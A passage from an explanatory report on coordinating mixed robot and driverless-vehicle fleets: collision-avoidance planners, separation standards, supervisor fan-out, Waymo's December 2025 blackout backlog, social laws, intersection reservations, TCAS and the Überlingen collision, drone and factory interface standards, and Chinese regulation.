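where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness counts. With distances in metres, *h* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.99, the factor is 0.98 at two metres and 0.34 at 20 cm. Combinations in which two paths nearly touch become very unlikely, while those in which the robot and a person each give way a little remain likely. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most likely combination, then repeats the calculation.

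The team tested this in a busy university cafeteria, where a robot had to cross six metres of floor among people getting lunch. An operator followed the robot and stopped it whenever it was within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The team counted the runs that the operator stopped as unsafe.

| How the planner treats people | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
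| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Predicts cooperation, one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Predicts cooperation, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |

The first planner often crept along the walls, where the robot's steering was not precise enough. A simpler planner that only drove straight ahead and braked was always safe, but it could not get through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. The team also tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, in which each robot makes half the swerve, but with noisy measurements of people's positions, the robot sometimes failed to react even to a single person walking straight at it.

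A rate of 19% is still far too high for a robot without an operator beside it. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the autonomous planners consistently failed. People who steered the robot by remote control had no unsafe runs. The team acknowledges that the operator's presence may have affected the crowd.

Expecting cooperation is risky because some people can't or won't step aside. It seems reasonable for route planning to rely on cooperation, but not for emergency braking to do so. Stopping also has a drawback. Trautman and colleagues point out that people find a stopped robot hard to interpret, since it might be switched off or waiting for them to pass.

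### Separation limits and a person among several robots

Workplaces can set stricter rules than cafeterias. Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic Safety*, cite a model with four layers of protection for people who work near robots: a monitored stop, guiding the robot by hand, speed and separation monitoring, and limits on power and force. Speed and separation monitoring means that the robot slows down or stops before a person can reach it. ISO/TS 15066, the specification that also lists force limits, calculates the minimum distance in roughly this way:

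*S* = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + *b* + *m*.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed, t_r its reaction time, t_b its braking time and *b* its braking distance. The margin *m* covers measurement errors and how far a hand can reach into the protected area before a sensor detects it. If the person's speed isn't measured, the specification sets v_h to 1.6 m/s.

A robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², with a margin of 20 cm, has to stay 1.77 m away from people when moving at 1 m/s. Well over half of that distance allows for the person continuing to walk while the robot stops. At 0.25 m/s, 79 cm is enough. The specification is for industrial robots, and driverless trucks have their own standard, but the same reasoning applies to both.

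The formula deals with one robot and one person at a time. It covers a person who backs away from one robot towards another, because the second robot's stopping distance is already calculated for a person approaching at full speed. It doesn't cover a person who is trapped in a narrow aisle when a robot stops at each end, even if both stop at the correct distance. It also doesn't cover a robot that has stopped correctly and is then hit by another.

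An accident similar to this last case happened on 28 March 2019 at a Menard site in Eau Claire, Wisconsin. According to an accident record reproduced by RecallCheck, a worker was steering an automated vehicle by hand when it swung round and hit a second one, breaking the worker's leg between them.

A stalled vehicle creates another danger, because someone has to walk into the other vehicles' routes to deal with it. On 12 June 2021, a worker at Silgan Dispensing in Grandview, Missouri, was attending to a stalled automated vehicle when a second vehicle struck him in the leg with its forks, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, which draws on a record from the US workplace safety regulator. RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview* adds that the blow broke his right shinbone. He needed hospital treatment.

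Neither account explains why the second vehicle did not stop. Its sensors may have missed the worker, perhaps because the stalled vehicle hid him, or may have detected him too late. Central planning might not have helped. A server that tracks which robot has to wait for which would keep other vehicles off the map point where the stalled one stands, but the worker may be standing on the next point. To protect him, the server would also need to know that he is there and close the area around the stalled vehicle.

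The stalled vehicle can also be dangerous. FACE, a US programme that investigates deaths at work, describes a man killed in 2015 beside a laser-guided vehicle stopped by an obstacle. The vehicle was not in emergency stop mode, so when the obstacle was removed, the vehicle's system reset and its raised forks came down on him. A safe repair procedure therefore has to include locking the stopped vehicle as well as keeping the others away.

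### How many robots one person can supervise

Benford and colleagues describe workshops in which professional dancers improvised with two linked robot arms while two team members stood by, one for each arm, to press an emergency stop. Few fleet operators could afford one supervisor per robot.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots one person can manage, which they call fan-out. They use two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person then needs to get it going again. Each robot takes up a fraction IE/(IE + NT) of the person's time, so

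fan-out = (IE + NT)/IE = 1 + NT/IE.

If each robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one supervisor can handle ten robots, so the fan-out is ten. The supervisor spends a minute with each robot and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

Interaction effort is hard to observe because most of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure the fan-out and use the equation to calculate the effort. If one person can keep five robots busy and each robot works alone for eight minutes, the effort is two minutes per robot.

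The estimate is usually too optimistic, partly because effort grows with the number of robots. The supervisor has to choose which robot to help and then find out what has happened to it. If this adds six seconds for every robot in the group, the fan-out in the example falls from ten to six. Switching is harder still when the robots are of different types. Olsen and Goodrich think that the work of catching up with each robot's situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are.

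Software can choose which robot a supervisor attends to next, but a poor rule may be worse than taking turns. If it always picks the robot making the least progress, it will keep picking one with a broken wheel. Neglect time can also be a misleading measure. A designer can increase it just by making the robots slower, and supervisors who don't trust a robot shorten it by stepping in before they are needed.

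The fan-out of ten assumes that the robots need help at regular intervals. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation shows that each robot waits about two minutes for the supervisor to become free, even though the supervisor is idle 17% of the time. This calculation still assumes that the robots need help independently of one another.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

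On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. When one of these cars is unsure how to proceed, it requests remote assistance. The person who responds advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it, and the car then normally continues.

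Waymo's account of the power cut, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They may also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

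Frances Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the area affected by the outage between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two such stoppages per car.

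The same surge slowed the telephone line that Waymo runs for emergency services, according to a summary of a city hearing by SFCTA, the county's transport authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers trying to get stalled cars moved called the line 31 times, and that in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer. The mayor eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive. Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

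How often the cars blocked emergency vehicles remains unclear. In January, a Waymo representative told the state regulator there had been a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the city hearing in March, officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind stopped cars.

Waymo's account suggests that people could not answer the cars' requests for help fast enough, not that the cars had lost their mobile connection, as several experts first suspected, or had a system failure like the one that police reported in Wuhan. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, who called it an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because the rule for when a car should ask for help is part of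 its software. The rule was sensible for a single car but failed because hundreds of cars were following it in the same blackout.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. After Waymo cars stalled in the gridlock of 4 July 2026, the mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars at major events and in emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026)).

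### When requests arrive faster than answers

Such a backlog can grow quickly even when a company seems to have ample capacity. Suppose its remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 100. If a power cut raises that to 900 an hour, the queue grows by 300 every hour. After one hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take half an hour to reach the front. After two hours, 600 are waiting, and a new one will take an hour.

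If the power now comes back and requests fall to 100 an hour, clearing the queue still takes 72 minutes. Ten per cent more staff would have cut the wait after two hours only from 60 to 44 minutes. To keep the queue from growing, the company would have needed 50 per cent more staff or a third fewer requests from the cars. A real queue would level off eventually, because a waiting car makes no new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped in the road.

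In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suggests that the way a company manages its queue of requests can make matters worse than a staff shortage alone would. He has observed poor systems for sorting and assigning requests across the industry. He calls it speculation that this explains what happened during the blackout, and says the cars may instead have lost their connection or rejected the advice they received. He later added Waymo's statement about the backlog, which fits the queueing explanation best but doesn't describe how the company sorted its requests.

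Delays can cause further delays. An answer that arrives an hour late may no longer fit the situation, so the car has to send another request. In the invented example, if this happens with one answer in six, 100 requests an hour return to the queue. The queue then grows by 400 an hour instead of 300, reaching 800 requests after two hours.

Sorting the requests by urgency would shorten the wait for some cars and lengthen it for others. Suppose 100 of the 900 hourly requests come from cars that are blocking a junction. If staff answer those first, these cars hardly wait. The other 800 requests share the remaining capacity of 500 an hour, so after two hours the newest of them waits 72 minutes instead of 60. Sorting is worthwhile if the cars that wait longer are parked at the kerb.

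Smith was also struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, a problem he has experienced himself. Suppose car A is stuck behind car B, and A's request is 100 places ahead of B's in the queue. A gets permission to go but can't move, and by the time B's turn comes ten minutes later, A's permission may be out of date. Smith points out that clearing such a jam could require freeing particular cars first, or several together, which may be hard for a system that treats every car as independent. This is the same problem as deadlock between robots, except that a person at a desk has to notice it from separate requests.

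### Safeguards that wait for a person

Many safeguards for robots end by referring doubtful cases to a human. The governance layer by Qin and colleagues, for example, can pause a robot's action and refer it to a supervisor. This works well for one robot, but robots in a fleet share their supervisors, and a single event such as a blackout or a flooded street can make most of the robots ask for help at once. An operator who plans for the average number of requests will have too few supervisors during such an event, when their answers matter most.

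Staff under pressure may keep up by deciding faster. In the invented example, 20 people who answer 600 requests an hour have two minutes for each. To answer 900, they would have 80 seconds. The queue would disappear, but staff might take less of the care that makes human approval useful, and a count of answered requests would not show this.

A robot's behaviour while it waits is therefore part of the safeguard. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, so that a car can't meet it by pausing in a lane of moving traffic. Where possible, a car should get out of the way before it asks for help, while it can still move.

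Supervisors can also answer a question once for many robots. They could approve one rule for every dark traffic signal in the affected area instead of confirming each crossing, much as Waymo's update now gives all its cars the same information about an outage. This would remove most of the queue, but a wrong decision would reach every car, making the approval a possible common-cause fault. A second person should probably check the rule, and the operator should be able to withdraw it quickly.

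An ordinary day shows little about whether any of this works, because the queue of requests for help is nearly empty. Smith and the legal scholar Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for overwhelmed remote assistants and recovery crews, and Koopman wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills with city officials. To test the queue, such a drill would need hundreds of real or simulated cars to send requests within the same few minutes.

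## Shared rules between separately owned machines

Remote staff can clear a jam among their own company's robots, but they can't give orders to another company's. Robots with different owners therefore need rules that the owners accept before the robots meet. The problem predates delivery robots. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) mentions a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each with its own programmer. No programmer could foresee what all the others would do, and negotiating every encounter might take up most of the robots' time.

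### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz's solution is a social law, which lists actions and the conditions under which robots may not take them. "Never drive on the left side of an aisle" is an example. A law is useful if every robot can still get from any important state to any other, such as from one workstation to the next, by a legal plan that is certain to work whatever the other law-abiding robots do. A ban on all movement would prevent collisions but not be useful. The doorway rule "yield if the other is near" is not useful either, because it leaves neither robot a plan that is certain to get it through.

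Familiar traffic rules can fail this test too. If robots must give way to traffic from the right and four of them reach a crossing at the same moment, one from each side, none may go, because each has another robot on its right.

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed several laws for robots on a square grid with an even number of points along each side. Under the simplest, every robot moves at every step along a single loop that passes through all the points. Since all the robots advance together, they can't collide, even without sensors. On a 100 by 100 grid, however, a robot may need 9,999 steps to reach the point directly behind it.

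Another law assumes that robots can detect others one point away. It works roughly like this:

- Some rows and columns serve as main roads. They are all one-way, and neighbouring parallel roads run in opposite directions.
- At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first. In a tie, the robot on the column has priority.
- Each block between the main roads has one entrance, one exit and a prescribed pattern of movement inside.

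A trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid then takes about *t* + 2*n* steps, plus terms that become negligible only on large grids. A 100-step trip on the 100-by-100 grid could take 300 steps or more. The guarantee also holds only on sparse grids, where the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of *n*. Another law allows the number of robots to grow in proportion to *n* and gets each robot to any goal within 4*n* steps, but it leaves them less freedom to plan their own routes.

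### Finding a law that works

People devised these laws by hand. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, so it is probably intractable for large cases, as is planning the best routes for a fleet. The difficulty matters less for laws because a designer has to find each one only once. Finding a law is also easier for robots whose state splits into a few separate parts, such as position and arm angle, as long as only a few laws affect each part.

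Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots*, present an algorithm that generates useful laws for grids with obstacles. The grid must be 2-connected, meaning it stays in one piece if any single point is blocked, so a room with one narrow doorway does not qualify.

Narrow doorways are awkward for traffic laws because robots have to use them in both directions. Herbert Robbins proved in 1939 that a connected town can make every street one-way, and still let people drive from anywhere to anywhere, if and only if no single street is the only connection between two parts of the town. A narrow doorway is such a connection, so a law has to separate the robots in time instead of space.

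All of these guarantees assume that every robot obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open how vulnerable their laws are to robots that don't.

### Making robots obey

*Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits Jones and Sergot with the distinction between regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, and regulation, which leaves it possible but gives agents reasons to comply. Later work relies on this distinction. For example, a bank can regiment its own records so that no account is overdrawn, but it can only regulate whether a customer writes a cheque for more than the account holds.

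Regimentation means making a rule impossible to break, as when a building's owner fits a door that opens for one robot at a time. On a public pavement, nobody controls every company's robots, so rules mostly have to work through monitoring and penalties. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, note the usual view that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible. For example, a robot that physically can't enter a lane without permission can't enter it to let an ambulance past.

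A penalty deters a violation only if

*qF* > *g*,

where *q* is the probability of detection, *F* the fine and *g* what the robot's owner gains. If jumping a queue saves two cents' worth of time and one violation in ten comes to light, the fine has to exceed 20 cents. Grossi and colleagues warn against setting penalties too high as well, because an agent that has already broken the rule then has nothing left to lose. If a delivery company forfeits its permit the moment a robot blocks a ramp, for example, the penalty gives it no further reason to move the robot quickly.

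Grossi and colleagues also describe a compromise, routine in databases, in which an agent may act first and the system undoes the action if it breaks a rule. With robots this works only for some actions, since the system can send a robot back out of a lane but can't undo a collision. Qin and colleagues make the same point about enforcement in general, noting that a dropped object or a crash has lasting effects, while blocking a message does not. Penalties are therefore a poor substitute for preventing the actions that lead to the worst outcomes.

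### Reserving a place at a crossing

Rules also have to determine which machine can use a shared space when several need it at once. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed a reservation system for driverless cars at road junctions in 2004 and developed it over the following years. A computer at the junction divides the surface into tiles. An approaching car sends its arrival time, speed, size and intended path, and the computer works out which tiles the car would cover at each moment. If they are all free, the car gets a reservation. Otherwise it has to slow down and send another request, and it may not enter the junction until it has a reservation.

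Suppose two single-lane roads cross, traffic keeps to the right, and the junction has four tiles, each of which takes half a second to cross. A northbound car reserves the south-east tile from 0 to 0.5 seconds and the north-east tile from 0.5 to 1.0. A southbound car reserves the two western tiles over the same second. A westbound car requests the north-east tile from 0.5 seconds, but the northbound car has already reserved it. The westbound car slows down, requests the tile again and gets it from 1.0 seconds, so no car has to stop.

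Cars reserve their whole path in advance, which also avoids gridlock inside the junction. Without reservations, four cars could each drive onto their first tile and find another car on the next one.

In Dresner and Stone's simulations, cars lost far less time than at traffic lights. But when traffic is heavy, serving cars in the order of their requests can reduce the number that get through. Suppose a car needs one second if it follows another from the same road, and two seconds if the previous car came from the other road. The junction then handles 1,800 cars an hour if the roads alternate car by car, and about 3,270 if they alternate in groups of ten. If 2,400 cars arrive each hour and their requests alternate between the roads, the queue keeps growing under this fair-looking rule, while a traffic light with long enough phases might cope.

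A car could cheat by booking several slots and using the best one, or by posing as an ambulance. Limiting each car to one reservation and checking identities would prevent most of this. An honest car can also waste a slot if it reserves one while the car in front has none, because it will be blocked and can't reach the junction in time.

Pedestrians are at a greater disadvantage than any car because they can't request a reservation. Dresner and Stone added traffic lights for human drivers and let automated cars with a reservation go through on red. Pedestrians would need their own signal phase, during which the computer grants no reservations that conflict with their crossing.

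### Paying to go first

An auction takes into account how urgent each trip is, which first come, first served does not. Suppose robots A and B meet at the doorway, and waiting would cost A's owner five cents and B's owner three. Each robot sends a sealed bid, and the higher bidder goes first and pays the amount of the lower bid. If both bid what waiting would cost their owners, A goes first and pays three cents.

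Under this rule, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, neither robot can gain by misstating its costs. Bidding more than five cents would change the result for A only if B had also bid more than five, and A would then pay more than it saves by not waiting. If A bid less than five, it might lose to a bid of four, when winning at that price would have saved it a cent.

The argument covers a single auction between two robots, and queues complicate it. For example, the robot at the front of one queue might lose only one cent by waiting, while each of the four robots behind it loses two. The queue would lose nine cents in total, so it should beat a rival bid of five. If only the front robot bids, it loses the auction. If the others may contribute, each has an incentive to leave the payment to the rest.

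Who gets the money also matters. Paying the company whose robot waits seems fair, but a company could then earn money by sending idle robots to loiter at busy doorways. If the building's owner keeps the money, the owner has a reason not to widen the door.

Most people would instead object that auction bids measure what an owner will pay, so a parcel company may be able to outbid a charity that delivers medicine. Giving every robot the same daily budget of tokens to bid with would reduce the company's advantage, but the company could get more tokens by registering more robots.

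### Writing down the rules of the road

Drivers already have rules for shared space, but people wrote them for other people. A program can't apply "keep a sufficient distance" until someone defines "sufficient". In 2020, Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues translated German motorway rules into temporal logic, the kind of language that RoboGuard uses for its constraints. In simplified form, the rule about distance becomes

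G (behind ∧ ¬recent_cut_in → gap ≥ d_safe).

A car behind another must keep a safe gap at every step, unless the other car has just cut in. Without this exception, a car would break the rule whenever another pulled in too closely ahead of it.

Traffic rules also conflict. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks, in which each rule gives a possible path a violation score and the rules are ordered by priority. If every rule is ranked against every other, the car picks the path with the lowest score on the top rule, breaks ties with the next rule, and so on.

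Suppose a van is parked in a lane beside a solid centre line. The rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, give way to oncoming traffic, stay on one's side of the line and continue the trip. A score of 1 means a violation.

| Option | Collision | Giving way | Solid line | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overtake when the road is clear | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
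| Stay behind the van | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The car stays behind the van, possibly for hours. If the last two rules change places, it waits for a gap and overtakes, as most human drivers would, although this breaks the lower-ranked rule. The order therefore determines whether the car eventually makes progress (liveness), and someone has to choose it. Rulebooks need not rank every pair of rules, so an authority could fix the most important rankings and leave the rest to manufacturers.

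People whose interests rank low in the order lose whenever there is a conflict. Other road users can also exploit the order once they know it. If avoiding a collision always outranks taking one's right of way, as it surely should, the car will always yield to a driver who pushes in front of it. The car can't deter such drivers by holding its course, so recordings and fines would have to deter them.

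### How airliners agree on opposite manoeuvres

Airliners have had a working shared rule for avoiding collisions for decades. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends a query to the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. It uses the replies to estimate the time to closest approach, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. Two airliners 15 km apart, flying head-on at 250 m/s each, are 30 seconds from closest approach. If the danger persists, TCAS instructs the pilots to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach.

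Suppose both crews take five seconds to react and then climb or descend at 7.6 m/s. Each aircraft changes its height by 190 metres in the remaining 25 seconds. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass 380 metres apart. If both climb, they are still at the same height as each other.

The devices therefore have to choose opposite directions, which they coordinate by radio without involving the pilots. The first device to choose "climb" sends the other an instruction not to climb, so the other has to choose "descend". If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the device on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Every address is unique, so there is never a tie. The two robots at the doorway lack an arbitrary difference of this kind.

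On 1 July 2002, coordinated collision-avoidance devices on two aircraft failed to prevent a collision above Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were at the same height on crossing courses. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, with part of the warning equipment off for maintenance, and noticed the conflict late. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, the devices signalled the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their device, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

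| | Boeing descends, as its device instructs | Boeing stays level, as the controller expects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs, as its device instructs** | They pass | They pass |
| **Tupolev descends, as the controller instructs** | Collision | They probably pass |

Neither instruction to the Tupolev was dangerous in itself. The devices had coordinated their instructions with each other, but the controller was not part of that coordination and didn't know about it. The German investigators found that the rules on what pilots should do when a controller and a device gave conflicting instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller and the other followed its device.

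The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow the device even if a controller says otherwise. Once a crew reports an instruction from the device, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. A later version of the software, 7.1, is also better at detecting when one aircraft isn't complying and at reversing the instructions in response. European airliners have had to carry version 7.1 since December 2015.

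A delivery robot may take orders from a planner, a safety filter and a remote supervisor. If it agrees to wait for another company's robot and its supervisor then sends it forward, the other robot is still acting on an agreement that no longer holds. A shared rule therefore has to state which source of instructions takes priority, and a supervisor who overrides an agreement needs a way to notify the other side.

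### How drone operators exchange planned flights

TCAS resolves conflicts seconds before a collision. Drone operators can avoid many of them before take-off by comparing plans. ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes a specification for this, F3548, under which operators or the companies that provide their traffic services go through these steps:

1. The operator describes the flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time.
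2. Its service provider asks a shared directory which other providers have flights in the area. The directory stores only who has plans where, not the plans themselves.
3. The provider gets the details directly from the others and checks whether any blocks overlap in both space and time.
4. If there is an overlap with a flight of equal priority, the newcomer has to change its plan.
5. The provider registers the new flight, and has to prove that it has taken the latest version of every neighbouring plan into account. If another plan has changed in the meantime, the directory refuses the registration and the check starts again.

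Without the last step, two operators planning at the same moment could both find the same airspace free and book it, like the two driverless cars that move into the same empty lane.

In 2024, the drone delivery companies Wing and Zipline began sharing airspace near Dallas using such a system. The European Union's rules for U-space, its designated drone airspace, have applied since January 2023 and also rank requests of equal priority by order of arrival. In August 2025, the US aviation regulator proposed requiring this kind of coordination for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight.

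First come, first served favours operators who can plan early. A company with fixed daily routes can book days ahead, whereas one that delivers hot food learns of an order minutes before take-off. Operators can also book more airspace than they need. A drone that flies 6 km at 20 m/s is in the air for five minutes. If its operator books the whole route for ten minutes, every part of it is closed for that long. If the operator instead divides the route into ten equal sections and books each for 90 seconds, a minute longer than the drone needs to cross it, the flight uses 15% as much airspace time. Without a limit or charge on bookings, operators have little reason to divide them this way.

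The exchange doesn't protect drones from anything that isn't in the plans, such as a helicopter with no filed plan or a drone blown off course by wind. A drone that leaves its blocks has to warn the others through its provider, but they then have to rely on sensors to avoid it.

### Messages for mixed fleets in factories

Inside factories, the most detailed shared rules so far cover the messages between robots and the software that controls them. VDA 5050 is an interface that lets one fleet controller direct robots from different manufacturers. The German car industry association, VDA, develops it with VDMA, which represents machinery makers. In April 2026, VDA announced version 3.0, the first to take account of robots that plan their own paths (VDA, 2026).

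Under VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), the controller sends each robot an order made up of points and the links between them, and releases the route piece by piece. If a robot loses its connection, it carries on to the last released point. The controller therefore has to keep that whole stretch clear even when it can't contact the robot. Releasing a long stretch lets the robot drive smoothly but blocks more of the floor.

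For robots that plan their own paths, the controller can define zones. A robot may enter a "release" zone only with permission:

- The robot sends a request before it reaches the zone. The controller can grant it, queue it or reject it. If no answer arrives in time, the robot has to stay out.
- The permission can have an expiry time, which the controller can extend.
- If the controller withdraws a permission, it has to assume that the robot still has it until the robot confirms the withdrawal.
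- If the permission ends while the robot is inside, the robot sends a warning and does whatever the zone's settings prescribe for that case.

These rules handle lost messages sensibly, because a robot may never treat silence as permission to enter. In another type of zone, a robot proposes one or more exact paths and may follow only a path that the controller has approved.

These rules don't determine which robot goes first. Suppose a corridor consists of two release zones, with robot A in the left one and robot B in the right one, and each requests entry to the other's zone. The controller can correctly answer "queued" to both requests forever. VDA lists resolving deadlocks among the minimum functions of a fleet controller, but explicitly leaves out the method, as well as routing and priorities. The document is voluntary, contains no safety requirements and doesn't allocate responsibility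 between operators and manufacturers.

VDA 5050 also assumes one controller. It lets a factory buy robots from several makers and plan for them as a single fleet, but it does not help two companies that each insist on running their own controller in the same hall.

### What ISO 21423 covers

ISO 21423, an international standard published on 14 October 2026, specifies communication between industrial mobile robots, their fleet managers and other equipment, such as lifts, automatic doors and alarm systems (ISO, 2026). Oitzman describes an earlier standard, from 2021, that was developed with the support of the organisation MassRobotics and lets robots from different vendors share information such as their locations.

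The draft of ISO 21423 excluded safety-related requirements and machines on public roads, according to ISO's abstract. The final version keeps both exclusions. Its scope states that the document "is not safety-related" and contains no safety requirements. It also excludes navigation requirements and consumer, medical, military and entertainment uses.

The standard applies to workplaces where the people are adults of working age and the public isn't reasonably expected, so it doesn't cover Waymo's taxis or delivery robots on a pavement. It probably doesn't cover a hospital's robot and a parcel company's robot that meet in a public corridor either. A factory that adopts it still needs other standards for safety. One of these is ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, which sets out what companies must do to operate mobile robots safely, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial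 Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

China has its own national standard for the data interfaces of robot dispatching systems, GB/T 47864-2026, which takes effect on 1 February 2027, according to 优艾智合, a robot maker that helped to draft it. A manufacturer that sells worldwide may therefore have to support several interfaces.

### Whether exchanging positions is enough

O'Shei (2026), in the blog post *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets*, argues that a shared message format isn't enough to coordinate robots, because they also need rules on who yields. O'Shei also worries that vendors will use the standard to broadcast their robots' locations but keep traffic management to themselves. It is too early to tell whether they will, but the argument about yielding is right. If two robots are tied at the doorway, sharing their exact positions and speeds would confirm the tie but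 not settle which should go first.

Knowing other robots' positions helps in less symmetrical cases. A robot that learns early that another is coming down a narrow aisle can wait at the entrance instead of meeting it halfway. Positions can also reveal robots behind a corner, which sensors can't detect. This probably prevents many conflicts, but the ones that remain are those where both robots have equally good reasons to go.

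Exchanging intentions as well doesn't solve this, since both robots can announce the same choice. But the tie-breaker can be simple. TCAS uses transponder addresses, and robots could use serial numbers, with the lower number going first.

A fixed order like this would be less acceptable between competitors than between airliners, which rarely need it. If one manufacturer's serial numbers all start with 1 and another's with 9, the second company's robots will wait at every tie. The robots could reverse the order on alternate days, or toss a coin by radio. For the coin toss, each robot secretly picks 0 or 1 and sends the other an encrypted copy, then both reveal their numbers. If the numbers match, robot A goes first, and otherwise robot B does. Neither robot can control the result, because each must commit to its number before learning the other's.

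A robot might still withhold its number after detecting that it has lost. The safe rule is the one in VDA 5050, under which a robot that gets no answer stays out. If a silent robot lost by default instead, a radio failure at that moment would make each robot register a win, and both would drive into the doorway. Under the VDA 5050 rule, both robots wait when the link is broken, so they need a fallback that works without messages, such as a painted line that gives one direction priority.

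A painted line also works for people, who don't broadcast their positions and can't take part in a coin toss. A line would not have been enough for the taxis in Austin. They needed a rule about who reverses, ideally one that human drivers on the same street could also follow.

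## Law and public regulation of fleets

The companies whose taxis blocked one another in Austin could agree on a rule about which taxi reverses. If they don't, only a public authority can impose one. Authorities already have considerable power over driverless machines, but most of it applies to a single machine or the company responsible for it. A fleet can block a road even when every car has passed its tests and the company has all its permits.

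| Regime | Single machine | Company | Combined effect of many machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard, from July 2027 | Tests of the driving system | Safety management from design to operation | None reported |
| California's rules, adopted April 2026 | Test miles and safety case | Remote staff, response times, reports | Orders to clear an area, cuts in fleet size |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Design and testing | Duties of makers and sellers | Only for machines controlled as one unit |
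| EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI | Duties of suppliers and users | No specific rules |

### China's permit freeze and new standard

After Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan on 31 March 2026, the company suspended all its rides in the city, 凤凰网 reported. Chinese authorities stopped issuing robotaxi permits for several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). The freeze affected companies not involved in the outage. Momenta, which develops driving software, received a licence to test robotaxis in Shenzhen only when permits resumed in July, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026).

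A freeze slows the growth of all fleets at once, which few other rules do. It makes sense if regulators suspect that other companies' cars have the same fault. But it does nothing about the cars already on the road, and it holds back careful companies along with careless ones.

By 3 August, Apollo Go was running again in three Wuhan districts. 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) describes a limited restart on simpler suburban roads and notes that Baidu had still not published the cause of the outage or what it had changed. Other operators therefore can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness. Authorities have continued to issue permits since then. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports that in October the carmaker Xpeng announced a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou.

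On 4 August 2026, China's industry ministry announced a mandatory national standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers cars, buses and lorries at level 3, where the vehicle drives itself but a person must take over when prompted, and level 4, where no such person is needed within the vehicle's intended operating conditions. Manufacturers will have to test their systems in simulation, on closed courses and on real roads, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they also need a safety management system that continues after the vehicles are in use. Vehicles must have an override that deactivates the system, according to CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

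None of these reports mentions what a car must do when it can't continue its trip or loses its connection, the two most urgent questions Wuhan raised. The standard itself may well cover both.
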